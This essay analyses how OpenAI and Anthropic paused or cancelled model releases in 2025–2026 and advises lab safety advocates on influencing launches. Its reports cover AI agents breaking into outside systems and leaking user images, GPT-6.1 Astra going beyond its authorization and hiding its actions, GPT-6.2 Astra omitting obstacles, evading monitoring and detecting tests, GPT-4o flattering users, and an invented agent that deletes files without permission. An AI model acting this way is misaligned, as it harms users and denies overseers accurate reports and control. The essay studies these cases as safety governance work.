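### The flattering update of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A week later, the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that several changes had probably combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

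Before OpenAI launched the update, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so they had no score to support their impressions. The company relied on the favorable numbers and launched the update despite the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

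A larger trial with users would not have helped. People often enjoy flattery, so the model's flattery improved its results in a trial that measured whether users liked it. More data would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The public reaction explains the withdrawal better than the testers' earlier unease, which had not stopped the launch. But the testers' judgment did influence OpenAI's subsequent promise to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good.

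The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had specifically discussed sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI said its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged it. Whichever account is right, the people who sensed the problem had no power to hold the release.

### OpenAI slows down in August 2026

OpenAI began slowing its research in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune (2026), the company learned of the break-in a week later. It then stopped running its most advanced models in research where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it planned to release.

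A separate concern was Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, sets levels for dangerous abilities, including High and Critical. A model is Critical for hacking if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, without human help
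- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

The phrase "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue, so the work slowed without anyone having to show that Astra was Critical.

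In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Under a new rule, when its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. A worried engineer therefore does not have to persuade colleagues that the activity should stop.

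Sam Altman gave a broader reason, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment," according to Axios. He also told a journalist that the company's unreleased models showed various degrees of misalignment.

### Anthropic's case against a pause

Four days before OpenAI's August 18 announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. In it, the company maintained that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that Anthropic had nonetheless raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low." The company was also less confident than before in its assessment of its newest internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer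 detected improvements in ability.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz goes through Anthropic's argument claim by claim. Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to be good at doing harm in secret. It expected little catastrophic harm from the kinds of misbehavior it already knew about, and thought its safeguards would probably catch most of the rest.

Much of this depends on whether Anthropic would notice a problem, and Mowshowitz doubted that it would. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents it had previously missed, in which a model had reached the internet from a test environment run by an outside company. If each incident was a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding any of them.

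Other evidence also counted against Anthropic's position. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Anthropic had also decided months earlier not to promise that it would pause training even if competitors continued. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, weakened that commitment and added an appendix on competitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could end up "less safe." According to Firstpost,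 Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told an interviewer that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

The argument has some merit, but Anthropic had accepted it as a general policy before knowing which rival would be ahead or what that rival would do. In August, its closest rival was slowing down.

### Anthropic had paused too

The disagreement between the companies was smaller than it looked. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped some of its own work after the July incidents, which it disclosed only at the start of September:

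| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it paused | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, its largest planned training run, and Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and hacking tests of those models |
| For how long | Two weeks for the latest models, and until August 28 for the largest run | Several weeks for the training, and briefly for in-house tests |
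| When it told the public | August 7 and 18 | September 1 |
| What was still on hold in early September | Some small experimental runs | Some high-risk training environments |

Anthropic's pause followed incidents from July and lasted several weeks, so part of it was probably under way on August 14, when the company maintained that no pause was required. The two positions can be reconciled, because Anthropic was arguing against a halt to its most capable models as a whole, and Mowshowitz notes that the risk report covered events only up to July 15. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports that Anthropic had found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own test environments, although models had exploited some that staff had misconfigured.

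Still, the late disclosure meant that an OpenAI manager who opposed the slowdown in mid-August could have cited Anthropic as a rival that was not slowing down, and nobody outside Anthropic could easily have shown that this was partly wrong. American officials had made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles, on a much larger scale.

### Why the labs slowed down

The Hugging Face break-in best explains OpenAI's training pause. The company stopped some research immediately after the break-in, before the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28 and before the Astra results. In the first week of August, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security."

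Months earlier, two employees had reportedly warned executives about monitoring, but their dissent apparently did not produce the same protections. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring all training and tests in which models used tools, and it made this monitoring mandatory for its more capable models. The break-in would probably have forced this change without the employees, so the new rule's close match with what they had reportedly asked for is weaker evidence than usual that they changed the decision. They may have helped OpenAI find the gap faster, but only internal records would show this.

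Some people gave the wider staff more credit for the pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the July statement. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. His claim is plausible because several safety leaders had already left, and fear of losing staff can influence managers before anyone threatens to leave. But it is hard to test because the incidents that worried the staff also gave managers their own reasons to pause.

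OpenAI tied its decision to slow Astra's release directly to a threshold it had written more than two years earlier. The threshold had some legal force under SB 53, so OpenAI would have taken a legal risk by carrying on as before once it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. There is no sign that federal officials demanded the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, and the government's process for reviewing models was voluntary and unfinished.

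Applying the threshold still required judgment. Somebody at OpenAI had to decide whether a few days of results from Astra were worrying enough, and words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for argument. A company determined to launch could have called the same evidence inconclusive and continued until someone proved that Astra was Critical.

The share sales that both companies were preparing explain very little about why a company paused or launched a model, because they could have been a reason to do either. A company that delayed might lose customers just before investors set its value, but a second break-in could do much more damage. According to Axios, *The Information* reported that several Anthropic investors also wanted Dario Amodei to tone down his warnings of danger.

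### The release of GPT-6 Astra

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reported that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's framework still allowed a release if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, so the decision now depended on how well those safeguards worked.

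OpenAI's evidence came largely from comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. In another test, modeled on the break-in, the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very difficult task. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never tried.

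This was a large improvement, but a result of zero is weak evidence if there were few tests. If Astra had made no attempts in 100 tests, that would rule out only rates above about 3 percent (3/100). A model that businesses use for millions of tasks could misbehave often even at a much lower rate. It could also behave better in tests than in real use if it detects that it is being tested.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A limited group of organizations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days. Researchers worried that the new model was harder to monitor than earlier ones, and OpenAI itself called the decline in monitorability serious. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the same week, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6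 Astra debuts*.

The release came 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown, but the length of the actual delay is unknown because the company had not given a launch date. The slowdown left some lasting conditions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a restricted group could use the strongest hacking abilities, and OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted that the safeguards would annoy some customers, which makes them harder to dismiss as publicity.

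### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned an October release for GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model that it expected to be much better at carrying out tasks without human help. On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had canceled the release, and the company confirmed it that day. The model fell just short of the bar for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

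Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, identifies them:

- **Authorized scope.** This evaluation checked whether the model stayed within what the user had allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra used outside tools and services and went beyond its assignment without asking permission.
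- **Reporting actions taken.** This one checked whether the model was truthful about what it had done during a task. GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely to hide what it had or had not done.

Overstepping is worse when a model also hides it, because a user can often correct overstepping that the model admits. If a model oversteps in 1 percent of tasks and hides a quarter of those cases, 0.25 percent of tasks involve hidden overstepping. If both rates double, that figure quadruples to 1 percent.

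Fixing the problem also involved a trade-off, which Jain described as one between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). A model that asks permission at every step is safer but much less useful to a customer who wants it to work on a task unsupervised.

### Dissent or routine testing

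Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, reports that OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing. This is a strong case by the usual tests for a course change, because OpenAI had a planned launch month, its staff found specific problems, and it cancelled the release for reasons that matched those problems. No supplier or technical failure would otherwise explain the cancellation.

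It is less clear that anyone had to be persuaded. Jain's team may have reported two poor results under a process everybody accepted, and product managers may have agreed at once that the model was not ready. Or those managers may have pressed for an October launch until Jain or someone above her refused. Her public statements are consistent with both versions and do not establish who made the final decision. If the first version is correct, the cancellation shows that OpenAI's testing worked, but it is little evidence of how the company treats people who disagree with it.

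Other pressures also favored cancelling the model. In September OpenAI admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, including that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. A new model that was more likely to exceed its instructions and hide that it had done so would have been hard to defend that month. These incidents probably made the decision easier, but the two evaluations, rather than the incidents, explain why OpenAI cancelled this model and kept selling GPT-6 Astra. There is no comparable evidence that a regulator or the planned share sale determined the decision.

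The most important difference from April 2025 may be that Jain had measurements. The testers who disliked the flattering update had only their impressions, while Jain could point to two comparisons with a model already on sale. After that mistake, OpenAI had also promised to let behavior problems block a launch. The promise may have helped, though by September the company had much more recent reasons for caution.

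Outsiders would need the dated launch plan, the full test results and the minutes of the launch meetings to settle this. They would also need to know about decisions that never became public. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after a newspaper reported it, and labs may have quietly dropped other models after a safety objection. Outsiders also cannot assume that labs held back every unreleased model out of caution. In August, Anthropic described its internal "Model 2" as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but it told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it never intends to release.

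### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after confirming the cancellation. Outside testers had received an early version on October 26. One of them, the biological risk group SecureBio, found a weakness that led to a documented change.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the group tested the model with the separate filters that screen requests about biology switched off. An early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to prevent biological misuse. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions a week later. After SecureBio's report, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

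This case is better evidence of influence than most of the public record on AI labs, because SecureBio's report gives dates and the change matches the finding. OpenAI could also accept this change much more easily than a cancellation, since it could strengthen the model and still launch in November. The normal filters had blocked the requests throughout, so the change mainly protected against those filters failing.

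OpenAI also adjusted when its models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that they had become easier to trick. But it is doubtful that the company fully solved the kind of problem that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

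OpenAI therefore released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one form of honest reporting, seven weeks after rejecting another partly because its reporting was worse. This suggests that "the bar" allowed a new model to do worse than the old one on some safety tests. OpenAI may have judged the decline smaller or less dangerous this time, or thought that better behavior elsewhere made up for it. Either judgment could be reasonable, but without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved enough or the standard became easier to meet.

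### What the cancellation cost

OpenAI does not appear to have lost much ground because of the cancellation. The company claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Customers who wanted an upgrade to the most powerful model waited 17 to 47 days longer than they would have for an October release, depending on which day OpenAI had planned.

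OpenAI also had other products to offer in the meantime, which made the decision much less expensive than it would have been for a lab with only one product. On October 7, it published safety results for updated versions of two smaller models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). On October 26, it published results for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

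Some costs would be difficult to see from outside. A business that chose a rival's model in October might stay with it for years, and nobody can say how well GPT-6.1 Astra would have sold. But a lab that cancels a launch can still study the model and use what it learns in the next one, so it gives up less than a lab that stops training. Jain's team was asking OpenAI to skip a release, a much smaller request than asking it to stop competing.

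## What safety advocates inside AI labs can do with this evidence

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 under a framework that its staff had argued about almost three years earlier. Saunders recalls in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the first draft did not say whether the company would release a model that reached the Critical level. A senior executive suggested that the company might sometimes want to release one. Saunders, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and several colleagues argued that the company should promise not to release models rated High or Critical unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI agreed.

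This is one participant's account, but it makes sense that advocates can get a rule adopted more easily before a model exists, because nobody has to give up a launch to accept it.

### Before there are results

The evidence for setting thresholds in advance is moderate. One threshold helped end torcetrapib within days and another slowed Astra, but the FAA kept backing a supersonic airliner that had missed its limits. The experiments in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) also give reason for caution. Senior executives were strongly inclined to continue with failing new products, and neither better information nor setting their own decision rules at launch helped much.

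An advocate should therefore try to have someone outside the launch team set the threshold and judge whether the model has crossed it, as the monitoring board did for Pfizer. The threshold should specify the test, the number of trials, the result that counts as a failure, and what happens if the model fails.

Advocates should also find out who can stop a release and who can overrule that person. Saunders remained uneasy about OpenAI's framework because its Safety Advisory Group could only advise the chief executive, who made the final decision. Having the person who can stop a release report to the board is a sensible remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with that arrangement did better in the financial crisis, but their data included only seven such banks.

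A board may also be too remote to help. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission and can technically delay or stop a release. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) cites an outside expert who pointed out that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions, and a former employee who doubted that the trust had meaningful power. An advocate could ask how a trustee would hear about a bad test result a week before launch and, if nobody knows, try to fix that first.

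Learning early which outside channels are lawful is mostly a precaution, since there is little evidence that it changes decisions. But someone who waits until launch week to look up the rules may easily contact a group that the law does not cover. The rules may also change. In November 2026, a panel of experts advised California to protect contractors and former employees too, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026).

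The evidence is stronger for preferring commitments that the company cannot withdraw on its own, though it comes from only a few cases. Advocates cannot negotiate a treaty like the 1963 test ban, but they can ask the lab to put a threshold in its published safety framework, where SB 53 gives it some legal force.

### Once a test looks bad

Comparing a new model with its predecessor has the best support of these recommendations. Thiokol's engineers and the testers of OpenAI's flattering update had no good comparison to show, and managers overruled both groups. The staff who tested GPT-6.1 Astra had one, and OpenAI dropped the model days or weeks before its planned launch, as Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. But the company had other reasons for caution by then.

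Saunders ranks kinds of evidence that a system is safe and puts "vibes" last. That standard should apply to the launch team too, because its feeling that a model is safe is no stronger evidence than a tester's feeling that it is unsafe.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If a lab accepts a 20 percent increase in a bad behavior at each of five releases, the fifth model misbehaves about two and a half times as often as the original (1.2⁵). NASA came to accept O-ring damage in much this way. Testers can avoid the problem by also comparing every model with the same older model.

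When a manager cites a rival, an advocate should ask what the company knows about it. The cases of the German bomb and the missile gap strongly support asking, but they give little reason to expect the answer to change the decision, since both American programs continued after the answer was known. Saunders warns against racing "your own shadow" and argues that a lab worried about China should have people tracking the data centers actually being built there. He also points out that a competitor that has stayed close by copying may not be able to overtake.

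Moderate evidence supports gathering colleagues before the deadline. About 700 OpenAI employees reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave together, but few safety objections will attract that many people. The main evidence for smaller groups comes from the health-care team whose members revived rejected ideas and from accounts like Saunders's.

Dated records are useful after a decision, when people disagree about who warned whom, though they rarely change the decision by themselves. An employee who loses their job may need to prove what they reported and when. Copying confidential files to a personal phone could give the company a legitimate reason to fire someone. It is safer to leave the evidence in the company's own systems, keep a private list of dates and recipients without confidential details, and ask a lawyer before taking anything else.

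### An invented release

In this invented case, a lab is seven days from launching an AI agent for office work, and a rival has announced that it will ship its own in ten days. In 200 test tasks, the new model deleted files without permission four times, while the model already on sale did so once.

Four deletions by the new model against one by the old is weak evidence. If the two models were equally prone to the fault, the new one would still make at least four of the five deletions about 19 percent of the time (6/32). The advocate, a member of the safety team, runs both models on another 1,000 tasks overnight and counts 23 deletions by the new model and 5 by the old.

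Before writing to the head of product, the advocate shows the logs to the engineer who built the file tools. The engineer notices that the count of 23 files wrongly includes three temporary ones that the model made itself. The head of product could have used that error to dismiss the whole finding. Without those three files, the count is 20 against 5, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 500 times.

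Customers give the lab's agent 200,000 tasks a day. At the rates in the test, the new model would delete files without permission about 4,000 times a day, compared with 1,000 for the old one. The advocate can ask for one of three things:

- **Cancellation.** The lab would give up the model. That is hard to justify unless the fault is beyond repair, which nobody has tried to find out.
- **A two-week delay.** The lab would launch eleven days after its rival instead of three days before.
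- **A restricted release.** The lab would launch on time with the software blocking all deletions, so that safety would not depend on the model's obedience.

The likely answers in this table are judgments informed by the historical cases, not measured odds:

| Request | Evidence | Route | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | The model "feels reckless" | A team chat, the day before launch | No reply until after the launch |
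| Two-week delay | 4 deletions against 1 | The head of product, six days before | "Get more data," and the launch goes ahead |
| Two-week delay | 20 against 5 | The head of product, five days before | Uncertain, with the rival's date weighing heavily |
| Two-week delay | 20 against 5, when the lab had agreed in the spring to wait if there were more than 10 | A safety lead who can stop the launch, five days before | Probably yes |
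| Restricted release | 20 against 5 | The head of product and the safety lead, five days before | Probably yes, even without a threshold |

This lab has no threshold, so the advocate writes a one-page memo, which the engineer also signs, recommending the restricted release and explaining the drawbacks of the other two options.

At the launch meeting, the head of product argues that customers will leave for the rival if the rival's agent can delete files and the lab's can't. The rival's launch date is public, so the only unknown is how much the lab would lose. The advocate asks for the sales records from the spring, when the lab launched a similar feature eleven days after the same rival. They show that 2 percent of customers left and half of those came back. The head of product agrees to the restricted release.

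The group then has to decide when to unblock deletions. If the engineers train the model on the tasks it failed, it may improve only on those. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for evidence that an improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra holds beyond the tests that revealed the problem. So people who had no part in the repair write 1,000 new tasks, and the lab will unblock deletions only if the model makes eight or fewer deletions without permission. A model as good as the old one would pass about 93 percent of the time, and an unrepaired one about 0.2 percent of the time.

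Five days after the launch, with the rival's agent on sale, a sales manager asks to unblock deletions early. The minutes of the launch meeting record that the safety lead must agree, and the safety lead refuses. A week later, the repaired model makes six deletions in the new tasks, and the lab unblocks deletions.

The advocate would have had fewer options if the head of product had refused. The safety lead could still have stopped the launch, if they really had the power to. Reporting the problem outside the company would have been a poor choice, because deleted office files fall far short of what California counts as a catastrophic risk. If the model had also hidden its deletions, asking for cancellation would have been much more reasonable, because customers could not have reported deletions they didn't know about.

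### How far the older cases apply

Labs differ from drug companies and weapons programs in ways that affect this advice:

| | Drug companies | Weapons programs | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A regulator must approve a drug before sale | The government decides what to build | US labs need no approval before a release |
| Staff equity | Some employees own shares | Scientists had no shares to lose | Many employees own very valuable shares |
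| Scarcity of talent | Companies can usually replace staff | Experts were scarce, but secrecy made it hard to act together | Researchers are scarce, though AI does more of their work each year |
| Speed | Trials often last years | A first test took years | New models can be weeks apart |
| Measuring harm | Deaths and heart attacks | Blast damage is predictable, political effects are not | No agreed measure of deception or loss of control |

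Regulation is probably the most important difference. Pfizer knew that the FDA would see its results. SB 53 lets labs design their own risk management. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. But the law leaves advocates inside a lab without a regulator whose approval the company needs, so a lab may find it easier to set aside a threshold that worked in a drug trial.

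Equity gives staff a personal reason to dislike delay. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, many of its employees stood to become millionaires, according to Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* An engineer with $3 million in shares would lose $300,000 if a cancelled launch cut the share price by 10%, as the end of torcetrapib did to Pfizer's. Anthropic seems to recognize the problem. Fore's *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* reports that the company asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero.

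Investors do not always punish caution, though. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading proves little, especially since rumors of a code-breaking discovery at Anthropic had spread over the weekend. Still, an advocate can cite the rise when a manager claims that any delay will sink the stock.

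Rapid development leaves less time for a warning to reach decision-makers, but cancelling a model sets a lab back less when the next one is only weeks away.

The advice about comparisons is harder to apply at AI labs because they lack agreed measures. The torcetrapib board could count deaths, but two teams at a lab may disagree about whether a model was deceptive or confused. Testing models one at a time may also miss dangers that arise when many work together. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the size of a group of AI agents can change how they behave.

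The weapons cases may make insiders at AI labs look weaker than they are. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) compares today's AI researchers with the Manhattan Project's scientists, who felt they had no authority to limit what they were building. But unlike those scientists, AI researchers can take a job with a competitor within a month, and some of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* run the companies they were worried about.

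### Proposals for governing the labs

Several recent proposals would give advocates the outside support they lack. The California panel recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to labs, so that labs could no longer choose who checks their work. A staff member at METR, which tests models for AI labs, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The panel also wanted labs to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and wanted state officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown.

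Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed a standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis had proposed one in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside each lab, and says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

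Amodei also proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Even two weeks would help dissenters, because they would know in advance when an objection could still change the decision. But Anthropic designs and runs the trial, so it can also end it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these arrangements makes releases safer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes closest, but it scores only what companies have written down. Among many other things, it checks for an executive risk officer and a committee that advises managers on risky decisions. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 25 percent on the officer, because its framework describes similar roles but not that one, and zero on the committee. An advocate can use these scores to see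 what a company's written framework lacks. But banks gained little from legally required risk committees, so a high score would not show that anyone listens to the officer.

A better test would track what happens to safety objections. Labs could give the inside evaluators a dated list of every objection to a release and the company's response. After a year or two, outsiders could see whether labs with a risk officer who reports to the board change their plans more often, and whether those changes turned out to be justified.

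### Objections

Some critics think safety advocates mainly make a reckless company look responsible. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler was describing only people he knew, but a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety also declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Anthropic replies that it is trying to make companies compete on safety.

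Both sides could be right, since a company can improve its rivals' practices and still take terrible risks. An individual advocate can at least check whether their work affects the company's decisions. They could list every objection they raised in the past two years and mark which ones changed a plan. If they raised eight and none did, they may be in the position of George Ball, whom officials regularly invited to disagree while the war in Vietnam escalated. Saunders adds other warning signs, such as being denied information or isolated from power, and thinks the safest response is usually to leave. He left OpenAI despite the promise he helped win, as did many others who had argued for it.

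Advocates may also be wrong about the danger. Baronchelli compared releasing a model like GPT-6.1 Astra to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but he acknowledged that the public information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer small, reversible requests when they would contain the danger. In the invented case, customers would have lost one feature for about two weeks if the alarm had been false. An advocate can also say in advance what result would make them drop the objection, and keep a record of their false alarms. Colleagues will probably trust the next warning more if the last one included a number and the advocate admitted that the warning was wrong.

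Recent experience at OpenAI suggests that short delays need not hand the lead to a less careful rival. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026. It cancelled a release days later and still launched a new leading model in November. Safety advocates can cite this example when managers object that caution will let a rival get ahead, as they often will.

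But delays add up. A lab that delays each of its six releases a year by two weeks could lose twelve weeks, which may be most of its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei is more optimistic about what careful companies and domestic rules can achieve. Neither view rules out holding back one faulty model for two weeks, but an advocate who expects to make that request often should also support rules that would make rivals wait.
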